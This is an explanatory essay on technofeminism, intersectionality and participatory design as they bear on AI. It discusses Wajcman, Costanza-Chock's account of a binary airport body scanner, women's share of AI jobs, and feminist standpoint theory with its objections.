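# Technofeminism and community-led design: who gets to shape technology and AI

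## The basic ideas: technofeminism, intersectionality and participation

Technofeminism is a strand of feminist thought concerned with who decides what a technology is for and how it works. Technofeminists argue that a narrow and mostly male group decides, and that this group builds its own assumptions into technology, usually without noticing, leaving everyone else to live with them. This argument rests on a more general claim that technology and gender relations shape each other, so nobody can understand either one alone. Researchers and activists have since combined technofeminism with intersectionality, which is the analysis of overlapping disadvantages, and the practice of designing systems alongside the people who will live with them. This combination leads to the political demand that people affected by a technology should share in designing it, or should decide whether it is built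 at all.

Apple's AirTag is a small tracker for finding lost keys and bags. *Resistance Technologies* (2025) describes how people quickly began using it to stalk and harass others, particularly women. Feminist scholars conclude from cases like this that anyone who designs a security or privacy system should count the abusive partner among the attackers to plan for. An engineer who imagines the attacker as a stranger has no reason to think about one who shares the victim's home. A woman with a tag hidden in her car isn't a user of the product and may never have bought anything from Apple. The term "affected community" is useful because it includes people like her. It means the people on whom a system acts or whose lives it changes, whether or not they use it.

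### Where the terms come from

The sociologist Judy Wajcman gave technofeminism its name. In *TechnoFeminism*, Wajcman (2004) sought a middle position between two older feminist views. One treated technology as a source of men's power and was pessimistic about women's prospects. The other was cyberfeminism, whose supporters expected the internet to free women from gender altogether. Wajcman argues that technology is "both a source and a consequence of gender relations". Relations between men and women influence what gets built, and what gets built changes those relations. If so, women can shape technology as well as be affected by it. In a later essay, *Feminist theories of technology*, she contrasted this view with technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic while society adapts, and with the idea that men and women have fixed natures. Wajcman and Young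 (2023), in *Feminism confronts AI*, applied this analysis to AI and its workforce.

The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which examined how courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. Judges tended to look for race discrimination or sex discrimination, one at a time. Crenshaw argued that what Black women face is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", so a court that checks for each separately can miss it. The term now covers any analysis of how forms of disadvantage, including poverty, combine into situations that none of them explains alone.

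Participatory design, in which the people who will live with a system help to design it, is older than both technofeminism and intersectionality. It began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s and grew out of earlier work with trade unions, which Aarhus University dates back to the 1960s. Its founders were trade unionists and software developers, including the Norwegian Kristen Nygaard. They worried that employers would use computers to cut jobs and make the remaining ones less skilled, and they wanted workers to have a say.

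*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between user-centred design, participatory design and co-design, which sound similar. In user-centred design, the usual process in industry, designers ask end users what they need and try out ideas with them, but the designers do the designing. Participatory design lets people without technical training contribute to the design directly, and it aims to challenge who holds power in the process. Co-design means creative cooperation from start to finish, typically without that political aim.

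Advocates of design justice ask who designs, who benefits and who is harmed, and want the communities most affected to lead. The idea took shape collectively at a session of the Allied Media Conference in Detroit in June 2015. Participants sorted the characters in three local "design for change" stories by those same questions, according to the first pamphlet of the Design Justice Network. A year later, thirty designers and community organisers met in Detroit to continue the work (Lee, 2016, *2016 Network Gathering*). The scholar and designer Sasha Costanza-Chock later wrote a book on the approach, *Design Justice* (2020).

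Participatory AI has no clear originator. An early milestone was *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, a 2020 workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Its organisers complained that designers typically have far more power over a system than the people it affects. Two years later, *Power to the People?* (Birhane et al., 2022) described a "participatory turn" in the field. By then people were calling very different things "participatory", from paid data labelling to community ownership.

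In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) defines participatory projects strictly enough to sort real cases for an atlas. A project qualifies if it develops, deploys or maintains an AI system and has a documented mechanism through which people can influence decisions about the problem, the data, the model, the conditions of use or the oversight. User testing without such influence does not qualify. The definition is fairly broad about who can participate. It includes frontline practitioners as well as affected people and their representatives, so a hospital that let its nurses shape a triage tool could count even if no patient had a say.

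### How the ideas fit together

Technofeminism explains how social relations become part of design. Intersectionality identifies the people whose experience designers overlook when they treat "women" or "users" as a single group. Participatory design is a way of including those people, and design justice adds a claim about who should be in charge once they are included.

None of these ideas strictly implies the next. Someone could accept everything Wajcman says about gender and technology and still conclude that the remedy is tighter regulation or better-trained engineers. The demand for participation needs a further reason, and Delgado and colleagues find two in the literature. The instrumental reason is that participation produces better outcomes, though "better" may mean closer to people's needs or merely more profitable for the designers. The normative reason is that it is right to include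 the people a decision affects. If participatory projects turned out no better than ordinary ones, only the normative reason would remain. But it doesn't establish how much say people should have, and measuring a system's quality can't settle that either.

Intersectionality also helps reveal whom participatory design leaves out. Costanza-Chock (2020), in *Design Practices*, cites the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro on a weakness of participatory design in the workplace. Managers and unions have both often valued women's jobs less, he notes, and this also affects whose contributions count in design meetings. A union can therefore represent "the workers" in the design process while leaving out the women among them.

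### The stages of an AI system

Most current AI uses machine learning, in which developers write a program that learns patterns from examples instead of following handwritten rules, as older programs did. Building such a system involves a series of decisions, and the people it affects could in principle take part in each one. For example, a city might want software that ranks applications for emergency housing.

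| Stage | What happens | What affected people could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Officials define the task, here ranking applicants by urgency | Whether to build the system at all, and whether ranking is the right task |
| Collecting data | Developers gather past applications and their outcomes | Which records may go in, on what terms, and what the records leave out |
| Labelling | People mark each example with the answer the system should learn | What "urgent" means, who does the marking, and how to settle disagreements |
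| Training | Engineers pick a type of model and a goal, and the program adjusts itself to the examples | Which mistakes are worst, and how much accuracy to give up for fairness or a clear explanation |
| Evaluation | Developers test the system on examples it has not seen | Which groups to test separately, and what result is good enough |
| Deployment | Caseworkers start using the rankings | Where the city may use them, and which decisions stay with a person |
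| Oversight | The city monitors results, handles complaints and makes changes | How to appeal, who may inspect the system, and when to switch it off |

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, defend a scheme much like this one. They start by deciding whether the use should go ahead, and they allow that the best solution may involve no technology. Public involvement looks least plausible at the training stage, since few applicants for emergency housing have views on model architecture. They reply that people can have views on its consequences, such as whether a caseworker can explain a ranking, or can leave the details to advocacy groups with technical staff. That seems right, but it still leaves a lot of discretion with whoever translates "we want it explainable" into a choice of model.

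Bachmann and colleagues also point out that somebody has to decide how much each group's preferences count, since tenants, caseworkers and taxpayers will want different things from the housing software. They suggest deciding this democratically too, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Their proposal is theoretical and draws on the mathematics of voting, and they did not test it on a working project.

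Documented projects most often involve people at the beginning and end of the process. Of the 131 projects in Mushkani's atlas, 85 involve people in formulating the problem, 72 in governance, 57 in evaluation, 37 in data collection and only 16 in training. One project can count at several stages. Mushkani assembled the atlas from public documents, found mainly through English- and German-language searches, so the numbers show where projects report participation but provide little evidence of how common it is or how much difference it made.

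The stage at which people are consulted matters because early decisions limit later ones. If the city first consults applicants during evaluation, they can report that the software ranks them badly, but the city has already decided to rank them. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) observe that most participatory efforts are brief or confined to a single phase. They propose a five-phase process that involves citizens in every phase and gives communities veto rights. They developed it in four workshops in Montréal with twenty participants: nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates. The proposal to move decisions closer to communities therefore came largely from professionals. One participant raised costs that are easily overlooked, saying that monthly meetings were sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

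### Diverse staff, consultation and control

People who agree that too few people shape technology may still want different remedies. The city in the example could hire programmers who have been homeless, hold hearings with applicants before the launch, or give a tenants' organisation the power to approve or reject the software. It could do any one of these without the other two, though public debate often treats them as the same thing.

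The case for more diverse staff starts from figures like those Costanza-Chock collected in 2020. Women held 26 percent of technology jobs in the United States, and Black women held 3 percent of computer programming jobs. Women's share of computer science majors fell from 37 percent in the 1980s to 18 percent in 2012, by one Google estimate. These jobs pay well, which is reason enough to make hiring fairer, but hiring has limits as a way of changing the products. Costanza-Chock points to research in which even diverse teams pictured a user from the dominant social group unless someone specified otherwise. The other limit is commercial and looks harder to remove. A team that mirrored the population perfectly might notice different things, but its goals would still be set by a firm that earns most by serving the largest and richest groups of customers.

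Consultation means asking affected people for their views while keeping the power to decide. Surveys, hearings and focus groups are usually forms of consultation. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban planning, arranged forms of citizen participation as a ladder, with participation for show near the bottom and citizen control at the top. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts user surveys and one-off consultations on the ladder's middle rungs, because they invite feedback without creating any enforceable right to influence the outcome. Consultation can still do good, since officials may learn something and act on it, but they choose the questions and which answers to act on.

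The dating app Tinder only partly met its users' demands for more gender options. In 2016, it began letting people display gender labels other than "man" and "woman", but, as Costanza-Chock describes, the settings that determined who saw whose profile still offered only those two.

Some methods treated as consultation involve none of the people affected. Design teams often work from personas, which are short descriptions of invented users, and one website generates them at random. Delgado and colleagues note that some researchers have used language models to produce synthetic user research. Critics use the term "participation-washing" for projects that are presented as participatory even though the people consulted had no real influence or benefit.

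Control means that affected people make the decision or can block it. Costanza-Chock asks that those most affected lead the design process and that communities own both the process and its results. Control differs from consultation in what happens when the community says no, because after a consultation the institution may go ahead anyway.

In Oakland, California, a city ordinance requires the police to get the council's approval before going ahead with surveillance technology, and a privacy commission outside the police department must review the proposal first. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a comparison of public-sector cases, traces this constraint to political organising that built legal authority outside the department, much as the early Scandinavian projects had relied on the independent power of unions. The control was still only partial, as the police refused the commission's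 requests for documents.

Giving a community control also raises the question of who belongs to it and who may speak for it, which consultation can put off. An institution that only consults can collect conflicting opinions and choose among them, but a community that makes the decisions has to settle its own disagreements, and some members will not get what they want. Costanza-Chock proposes working under organisations that people from marginalised communities already lead and can hold to account. Where no such organisation exists, or where two of them disagree, the designer or the funder will often have to choose whom to follow.

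## How technology takes on the assumptions of its designers

Arguments about hiring, consultation and control all depend on the claim that designers influence the technology they make. Technofeminists explain this influence in four steps. A narrow group of people gets the technical jobs. They take someone like themselves as the normal user. Their picture of that user shapes the product's specifications, measurements and default settings. People then organise their lives around the product, which strengthens the social arrangement that gave the narrow group its jobs. Each step needs its own evidence, which is stronger for some steps than for others.

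### Who gets the technical jobs

Wajcman traces the association of men with machines to the late nineteenth century, when engineering became a profession for white, middle-class men. The older term "useful arts" had covered needlework and spinning as well as metalwork and mining. By the 1930s "technology" had replaced it, and people took the new word to mean applied science, which excluded much of what women made and knew.

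In *Brothers* (1983), which Wajcman treats as a classic, the British feminist researcher Cynthia Cockburn describes how men kept control of typesetting in Britain. Employers wanted machines that would let them replace compositors, the craftsmen who set the type, with less skilled workers. The compositors accepted the machines but fought for and won the sole right to operate them, which kept unskilled women out of the trade. When computerised typesetting replaced type cast from hot metal, the men saw it as a threat to their craft and an affront to their masculinity.

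The conflict between employers and compositors also determined the design of the keyboard. Compositors worked on a linotype keyboard, which had its own layout. Employers chose the typewriter's QWERTY layout instead, both to weaken the men's hold on the work and to let lower-paid women do it. Because the employers chose a keyboard that suited lower-paid women, the case doesn't fit the simplest version of the technofeminist account, in which men design for men. Wajcman concludes that class and gender shaped the technology together.

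### From the imagined user to the product

Designers can use surveys and tests to find out who will use a product, but Rommes (2000) points out that they often form their picture of the user without noticing. She describes an "I-methodology", in which designers assume that everyone else is like them. They then build the product for a user with certain skills and responsibilities. Rommes calls these expectations a "gender script" when they follow a gendered pattern. Someone who lacks the expected skills will find the product difficult, and may well blame herself.

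Wajcman's example is the "smart house" of around 2000, including a "House of the Future" at MIT. Its designers worked on central control of heating, lighting, security and entertainment, and showed little interest in housework. They pictured the customer as a man who liked gadgets, much like themselves.

Manufacturers misjudged who would buy the microwave oven, which was developed from military radar technology. They expected single men to use it to reheat prepared food, so shops displayed it beside hi-fis and televisions, where it sold badly. The manufacturers then changed the product and the sales pitch, and shops moved it to the kitchen department as an appliance for housewives who still wanted to cook.

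Poor sales corrected that assumption, but others are harder to correct because they become part of the equipment. Wajcman cites Richard Dyer's work on photography, which describes how, from the mid-nineteenth century, people experimenting with film chemistry, aperture and lighting judged their results by whether a white face looked right. Cinema arrived some sixty years after the first photographs, and film-makers inherited those standards. They found it very hard to do justice to black and white actors in the same film, as even a director with no prejudice would have, and the black actors usually looked worse.

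### How the product strengthens the arrangement

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the American historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked why household machines had failed to free women from housework. As Wajcman summarises it, her explanation was that most households lived in their own house and owned their own small appliances, each of which needed someone at home to run it. A laundry serving a whole street would have used machines and labour more sensibly. Mechanisation barely changed the hours women spent on housework, and the new appliances made it easier to keep living in separate households with a housewife in each.

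Decades later, the economist Avner Offer also found no direct link between time-saving appliances and time saved, even after allowing for rising standards of housework. In *Feminist theories of technology*, Wajcman replies that appliances enter homes where doing the housework is already part of being a wife and mother, so a machine that speeds up one task doesn't change whose job it is.

The contraceptive pill is a more literal case of a product making its users fit an assumption. Wajcman takes the example from Nelly Oudshoorn, a historian of sex hormones. Gregory Pincus, the biologist who led the research, could have chosen a cycle of any length, but he and his colleagues thought of all women as basically the same, and he chose a regime that imitated the "normal" menstrual cycle. Women who take the pill therefore have a regular four-week cycle, whatever their cycles were like before.

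### Between optimism and fatalism

Some radical feminists of the 1980s thought women could not escape a cycle in which technology carries men's assumptions and then strengthens men's position. Maria Mies argued that it made no difference whether women or men controlled reproductive technology, because domination was built into it. Wajcman credits radical feminists with examining the design of technology when others had looked only at its misuse. But she objects that they treated women as naturally gentle and as passive victims, and underestimated how far women's own demand would drive techniques such as IVF.

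She makes a milder version of this complaint about her own book, *Feminism Confronts Technology* (1991), which ranged from food processors to the design of cities. She later wrote that it had shown men shaping technology to the exclusion of women but had paid too little attention to what women could do about it.

Cyberfeminists reacted against this pessimism. Sadie Plant, the best-known British cyberfeminist, argued in *Zeros + Ones* that digital networks have no centre from which men could control them. She also argued that networks suit women because women are used to fluid identities and to doing several things at once. She traced a female tradition from weaving to computer programming.

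Wajcman kept cyberfeminism's interest in women's agency and in the pleasure of using technology, but rejected most of the rest. Plant treats the internet as a cause of liberation and ignores the companies that run it. Her claims about women's nature repeat old stereotypes but present the traits as strengths, and some of her historical examples, such as the typing pool, were places where women did subordinate work. Wajcman also objects that treating digital technology as feminine, whoever owns it, makes political campaigning unnecessary.

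She is closer to Donna Haraway, the American scholar of science who also wrote influentially on how knowledge depends on the knower's position. Haraway's "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985), usually called the "Cyborg Manifesto", borrows the cyborg from science fiction as its central image. Haraway used this figure, part organism and part machine, to describe people whose lives and bodies technology already pervades. She thought there was no pure nature for women to return to, and urged feminists to take part in science and technology while continuing to criticize them.

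Wajcman accepts this and describes technofeminism as a fusion of cyborg feminism with the social study of technology. She worries that Haraway expects too much of the newest technologies and offers better metaphors than practical guidance. Haraway's practical example is the Danish consensus conference, in which a panel of ordinary citizens debates technology policy. Wajcman approves of such conferences but finds them "strangely pedestrian" as a model of cyborg radicalism. They are also the part of Haraway's politics closest to participatory design.

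Wajcman thinks the effects of a technology depend on who makes, owns and uses it. A mobile phone may give a young woman in the West more freedom, while miners in Central Africa dig the coltan inside it under semi-feudal conditions. Users can also find new purposes for a device, though how freely they can do so depends on their money and social position. On Wajcman's view, optimists and fatalists both wrongly treat a technology's effects as fixed, whether by its digital form or by its male origins, which would leave little point in arguing about design.

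### A worked example: the airport body scanner

In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock describes going through security at Detroit's airport in June 2017. The scanner mapped the surface of the body using millimetre waves, which pass through clothing. Costanza-Chock, who is transgender and nonbinary (neither simply a man nor a woman), expected trouble before reaching the machine.

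An officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) first had to choose "male" or "female" on a screen, and officers usually chose "female" for Costanza-Chock. The software then compared the contours of the passenger's body with a statistical norm for the chosen sex and raised an alarm if they differed too much. Either choice would have raised an alarm for Costanza-Chock, because "female" made a yellow block appear over the groin on an outline of a body, and "male" would have made one appear over the chest.

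An alarm leads to a hand search, and the rules called for an officer of the same gender as the passenger. A male officer said he would do it and walked over, but a female officer stopped him and asked which of them Costanza-Chock preferred. The answer was neither, but the procedure did not allow for that answer. The female officer did the search in front of a line of watching travellers, and Costanza-Chock went on to the gate.

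The button, the body model and the search rule all relied on the same assumption, that everyone has one of two kinds of body and an officer can tell which at a glance, so removing it from one would have left it in the others. The assumption also had a social effect of the kind technofeminists describe, since the system treated people who didn't fit the two categories as possible threats. Costanza-Chock inferred how the model worked from repeated experience of it, but TSA's *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*, a guidance page for travellers, supports the main point by describing a button for the passenger's gender and software that relied on it.

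When the scanner software was new, the National Center for Transgender Equality noticed pink and blue scan buttons in a newspaper photograph. It warned in *Traveling While Trans* that transgender people might continue to face more than their share of pat-downs, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why the design lasted.

TSA (2022) announced a gender-neutral algorithm for its scanners. Congress provided $18.6 million to finish developing and installing it, and in the meantime some passengers who set off alarms in sensitive areas would receive less invasive searches. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the announcement acknowledged input from "coalition partners" and that the updates should begin reaching airports in 2023. The agency now says on its guidance page that its scanners "historically" used gender-specific software.

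The politics have since moved the other way. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the word "gender" with "sex" throughout TSA's regulations, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS promulgates final rule to replace "gender" with "sex" in TSA regulations* (2025). This change in wording does not in itself alter what the software compares a body with.

### Who works in AI now

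Women are a minority in AI work, and a smaller one in the jobs with most influence over what gets built. LinkedIn found that women made up 26 percent of people hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with 50 percent in other occupations. *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* (Burleigh, 2026) reports from the same research that women hold 20 percent of "head of AI" posts and 18 percent of jobs as a "member of technical staff". Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) explains that the latter role often combines advanced research with engineering at AI labs. Across 27 countries, women hold 13 percent of top technical posts at AI companies. They fill 27 percent of all AI roles at these companies, compared with 31 percent at other employers, according to Carrier Management (2026).

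Some published figures are higher because they count different people. WomenTech Network reports that women made up 34.3 percent of all AI professionals on LinkedIn in the United States in 2025. That figure covers the existing workforce, while the 26 percent covers a year's hiring. The World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025) reports that the gender gap in AI talent narrowed in 74 of 75 economies between 2018 and 2025. LinkedIn's data depends on what people put in their profiles, and the Forum suggests that women may underreport their AI skills.

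In *When AI Met Gender*, Seo and Chung describe how the gender gap in AI can sustain itself. Women use generative AI less than men, partly because they rate their own competence lower and partly because housework and care leave them less time to learn. When they do use it, other people judge them less competent for it. Meanwhile, a mostly male workforce decides which tasks to automate.

### Do different teams build different products?

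These figures show who has the jobs, but not what other people would do with them. Ulnicane (2024) examined four prominent reports on intersectionality in AI and found that they share a causal story, in which a largely white and male workforce builds its biases into products such as voice assistants and hiring tools as part of a vicious circle. The story's first claim is that existing products reflect the people who made them, and the historical cases support it reasonably well. Its second claim, that a more varied team would have made something different, doesn't follow from the first.

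The founding studies reconstruct how a single product came about. A direct test would give the same brief and budget to teams that differed only in their members, and then compare the results. Wajcman can show that the designers of smart houses ignored housework, but nobody can rerun the project with a different team. Bath (2009) noted a related gap within feminist research, where most studies looked at users or at people's gender identities and only a few showed in depth how computing products themselves become gendered. *Searching for Structure*, a more recent article on computer interface design, reports that scholars agree that gender and technology influence each other but still dispute the specifics.

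Putting different people on a design team may change little unless they have authority over the specification, or someone tells the whole team to design for other users. Cockburn and Susan Ormrod followed the microwave oven from its design to the kitchen and found women working on it as home economists. Their knowledge of cooking was crucial to making the oven work, but the engineers didn't regard it as technical expertise, and the women had little influence on the design. Wajcman gives the lack of attention to browning food as a sign of this. Research collected by Costanza-Chock also found that diverse teams still tended to picture a user from the dominant group.

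None of this shows that diverse teams with real authority would build the same products as everyone else. Wajcman writes that more women in technical work "may bring significant advances in redesigning technology", and her caution seems about right.

### Markets, engineering and other explanations

Designers may also matter less than technofeminists suppose, because money, law and engineering limits determine much of what gets built. In one of Wajcman's own examples, gas and electric refrigerators worked equally well, but the electric kind won because General Electric could afford to develop and market it. The makers' assumptions about women had little to do with that outcome.

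Wajcman replies that markets and engineering are part of the social arrangement. Nobody knows what a new product will cost or earn, so firms have to rely on assumptions about their customers, as the microwave's manufacturers did. Technical reasons matter, she says, but someone still has to explain why people accepted a particular one when they could have challenged it. She cites David Noble's history of automatic machine tools in the postwar United States. Manufacturers could have recorded and replayed a skilled machinist's movements. Instead, they had technicians write programs to control the tools, because this would reduce their reliance on unionised workers. They still needed skilled machinists to run the machines.

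The machine tools example is good evidence that engineering leaves room for choice. It is weaker evidence for the claim about gender, since the managers' wish to control their workers is enough to explain the design. The scanner is a better case. The TSA planned its gender-neutral version as a software update to existing machines, so the hardware had never required two body models, though an engineer could have defended them on the ground that a narrower norm makes unusual objects easier to spot.

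Markets can also correct a designer's mistakes. Wajcman saw in 2004 that robot vacuum cleaners would find buyers, and companies have since sold many. Markets work best for people who can refuse to buy. An airline passenger isn't the scanner manufacturer's customer and can't choose a rival scanner.

Users don't always do what designers intended, as Rommes and colleagues point out. Men from the telegraph industry designed the telephone for business, but women took it up for conversation. Wajcman welcomes such cases as evidence that women can change a technology after it leaves the factory. These cases also mean that knowing a designer's assumptions isn't enough to predict a product's effects.

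A harder objection is that women designers can reproduce the same defaults, since they take the same courses as their male colleagues, inherit the same technical standards and answer to the same managers. Wajcman argues that technical workplaces expect women to fit into a male culture, so those who get in have good reason to work as their colleagues do. She expects this to change as their numbers grow, and notes that women are already well represented among computer science students in Malaysia. If she is right, software teams there should have a different picture of the normal user from teams in Europe or the United States. If they don't, customers, employers and inherited standards probably matter more than who holds the jobs.

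## Why affected people are said to know what designers do not

If hiring different designers may not be enough to change a product, another remedy is to involve the people who live with it. The usual reason for doing so is that they know things designers don't. Spelled out, this argument from knowledge needs five premises:

1. What people notice and come to know depends partly on their position in society. (Empirical)
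2. People whom a system burdens tend to know things about its effects that its designers miss. (Empirical)
3. Designers can't learn these things well enough in other ways, such as surveys, testing or hiring. (Empirical)
4. When affected people share in design decisions, their knowledge makes the system better. (Empirical)
5. Designers ought to make a system better for the people it affects when they can do so at reasonable cost. (Moral)

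If all five are true, affected people should share in design wherever the cost is reasonable.

The airport scanner supports the first two premises. Costanza-Chock knew from experience that either button would raise an alarm, and an engineer with a more typical body would never have learned this by travelling. But the example also casts some doubt on the third premise, because the TSA could have learned of the problem from the National Center for Transgender Equality's published warning, without inviting any travellers to help with the design.

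Most of the philosophical support for the first two premises comes from standpoint theory. Its weak claim is that social position affects what people notice, which few would deny. A wheelchair user, for example, notices kerbs that other people step over. Its strong claim is that marginalised positions can give better knowledge of some subjects than privileged positions do, and most of the dispute is about this claim. The case for giving affected people a share in design needs only a modest version of the strong claim, that they know something relevant that designers don't, but the case for putting them in charge needs more than that.

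### Hartsock and the worker's wife

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Marxist and other critical feminists in the social sciences of the 1970s. They took their model from Marx, who thought that people could properly understand the relationship between employer and worker only from the worker's side. The two look like equals making a free exchange in the labour market, but inside the factory the employer gives the orders and keeps the profit.

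The American political theorist Nancy Hartsock extended this to women in "The Feminist Standpoint", her 1983 essay in *Discovering Reality*, a collection co-edited by the philosopher Sandra Harding. Marx had described the employer striding out of the market with the worker trailing nervously behind. Hartsock follows the worker home, where he strides in front and a woman trails behind with the groceries and the baby. She argues that women were responsible for housework and childcare whether or not they also earned wages. This work kept them in constant contact with material needs that an employer could ignore altogether and a male worker could ignore after his shift.

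She argues that people at the top have a limited view of society, even when they mean well. They also have the power to organise society around that view, so everyone else has to live by it and it comes to seem like common sense.

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) summarises a plainer example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for people's bodies and the places they live in, which frees some men to spend their time on abstract ideas. The better the women do this, the less those men notice that it is work. Wajcman's smart-house designers fit this description well.

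### Collins and the outsider within

In *Learning from the Outsider Within*, the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1986) starts with a more specific group, Black women who worked as servants in white American households. Almost 60 percent of employed Black women did this work in 1940. They cooked, cleaned and looked after the children, so they saw the family's private life up close, but they knew they could never belong to it. They could see that their employers owed their status largely to racism and not to any special talent. Collins calls this position the "outsider within" and argues that Black women in universities occupy a similar one.

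Part of her explanation comes from the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that people tell strangers things they keep from one another, and that strangers see patterns insiders miss. Servants also learned things because their employers forgot they were there. Judith Rollins, a sociologist who worked as a domestic for six months for her research, was eating lunch in the kitchen when her employers began talking as though they were alone. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they showed no sign of noticing.

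The philosopher of science Alison Wylie adds that a servant's living depends on reading her employer correctly, while the employer has little reason to understand the servant. Her main example in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) is Barbara Neely's detective novel *Blanche on the Lam*. Its heroine solves a murder in the family she cleans for by listening, emptying the bins and asking other domestic workers what they know. The novel makes the argument easy to understand, but fiction isn't evidence that real servants had this advantage.

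The comparison with AI works only up to a point. Someone whose benefits depend on a welfare office's software has good reason to learn what triggers a refusal, and the office has less reason to learn how she lives. But the servants Collins describes worked inside the house, while most people affected by an AI system never see its data or attend the meetings where its owners decide what it is for, so they are not "outsiders within". Caseworkers who use the software every day, or workers who label its data, are closer to that position.

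### Objectivity from a particular place

Harding used standpoint theory to explain how research could become more reliable. When several laboratories repeat an experiment, differences in their results tend to reveal a bias peculiar to one team, but they don't reveal a bias that all the teams share. Scientific methods are also mainly for testing hypotheses and offer little guidance on choosing problems and concepts, so shared assumptions can enter before testing begins.

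Harding's remedy is "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to examine their own position and assumptions as critically as their subject, and to begin with questions from the lives of people the research community has excluded. She considers the usual standard too weak because it requires neutrality but only helps researchers detect the values on which they differ. Product testing has the same weakness. Engineers could have measured the scanner's accuracy on "male" and "female" bodies many times without asking why there were only two categories.

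In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) attacks the same ideal of neutrality, which she calls the "god trick" of seeing everything from nowhere. She argues that all vision belongs to a particular body or instrument and has limits. She learned this partly from walking her dogs, whose eyes have few cells for colour but whose brains devote a large area to smell. The camera on a spy satellite also has its own partial way of seeing. By "situated knowledges" she means knowledge that comes from a particular position, which the people who hold it acknowledge. In her view, people who claim to see from nowhere are irresponsible because nobody can hold them to account.

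### Why a standpoint takes work

None of these writers thinks that being a woman is enough to understand sexism. Hartsock describes a standpoint as "achieved rather than obvious", and chose the word "feminist" over "female" partly for this reason. Wylie distinguishes a social location, which people already have, from a standpoint, which they develop by thinking critically about how their location affects what they know.

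This takes work partly because disadvantaged people learn the prevailing explanations along with everyone else. As Rommes noted, a woman who can't operate a badly designed product may well blame herself. Each person also sees only her own case. Suppose the city's housing software gives an applicant a low ranking. She knows she didn't get a home, and may put it down to bad luck. If fifty applicants compare their cases, they may discover that the software marks down anyone who has moved often, and that many of them moved to escape violent partners.

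Henriques, Nicolau and Montague (2023), in *Frameworking for a Community-led Feminist Ethics*, apply this idea to community-led design. They say that people achieve a standpoint through political engagement, and they want communities to do the designing themselves rather than have others design for or with them. If they are right about standpoints, a company that invites a few affected individuals to an afternoon workshop will hear about their separate experiences but may learn little about what those experiences have in common. A tenants' association has probably already compared more cases.

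Social location can affect what people notice even when they haven't adopted a political standpoint. Wylie describes how archaeologists, most of them women, began to study gender. Nearly half of those who attended the first "Archaeology of Gender" conference, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Even so, she credits researchers in this area with challenging sexist assumptions in virtually every active field of archaeology. They came from the first generations of archaeologists in which more than 20 percent were women, and Wylie thinks their presence itself disrupted the profession's assumptions about gender roles. Archaeologists' questions changed after more women joined the profession, but attitudes to women were also changing outside archaeology, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from the new members.

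### Objections to the argument from knowledge

If all knowledge is partial, ranking some of it above the rest is hard to justify. A fair ranking seems to need a neutral position, and Haraway says there isn't one. The political theorist Susan Hekman raised a version of this objection in 1997. According to Wylie, Hekman complained that standpoint theorists promised a more objective account of society but never explained why starting from oppressed women's lives would produce one.

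Harding replies that beliefs can all have social origins without being equally true. Her examples include the theory that women's wombs wander around their bodies when they take mathematics courses. Haraway adds that relativists also perform the god trick, by claiming to be everywhere equally. Wylie's reply is the most useful for design. She compares accounts by ordinary standards, such as how well they fit the evidence and how much they explain, instead of seeking an absolute ranking. People can then investigate case by case whether a particular social position helps.

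I think this reply answers the paradox, but at a price.

The strong claim becomes a prediction about particular cases, so nobody can use it to assume that the community is right and the engineers are wrong. Designers can at least test the prediction, for instance by counting the faults that different groups of testers find.

Critics also object that standpoint theory attributes a single view to a whole group. Hartsock's essay was open to this charge because she set aside differences of race and class to look for what women had in common, though she admitted that this might make lesbians and women of colour invisible. She also relied on a psychoanalytic theory that girls grow up feeling more connected to other people than boys do because women raise them. According to Wylie, Harding pointed out in 1986 that advocates of a pan-African world view had claimed very similar traits for African men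 and women, which casts doubt on the idea that girls' upbringing explains them.

Later versions of standpoint theory dropped the assumption of a single shared view. Harding says there is no typical woman's life from which research should start, and that it should draw on many lives, some of them in conflict. Haraway denies that there is a single feminist standpoint. In 2003 Wylie reported agreement that a workable theory must not assume that a group shares an essence, or that its members automatically know more than others. This answers the objection, but it gives designers no rule for choosing between affected people who disagree, only a reason to listen to all of them.

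Another difficulty is that experiencing a harm doesn't teach anyone how to fix it. Wylie takes this point from the philosopher Uma Narayan, who argues that oppressed people know the details of their everyday oppression but may not know its causes, partly because oppression often includes being kept from education. Wylie's example is factory workers in Mexico's export zones, who know exactly how managers get more work out of them but may not know why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia. Similarly, a traveller can report that a scanner keeps flagging her without knowing whether a single body model would still detect weapons.

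Harding accepts much of this. Marginalised lives, she writes, supply the problems and the research agendas, "not the solutions". That is a good reason for affected people to work with engineers rather than without them. Teaching can narrow the gap in technical knowledge. *Building New Clubhouses* (Hedditch and Vyas, 2024) describes two workshops that introduced 15 refugee and migrant women in Australia to textiles with built-in electronics. But few travellers will have time to study the statistics of body scans.

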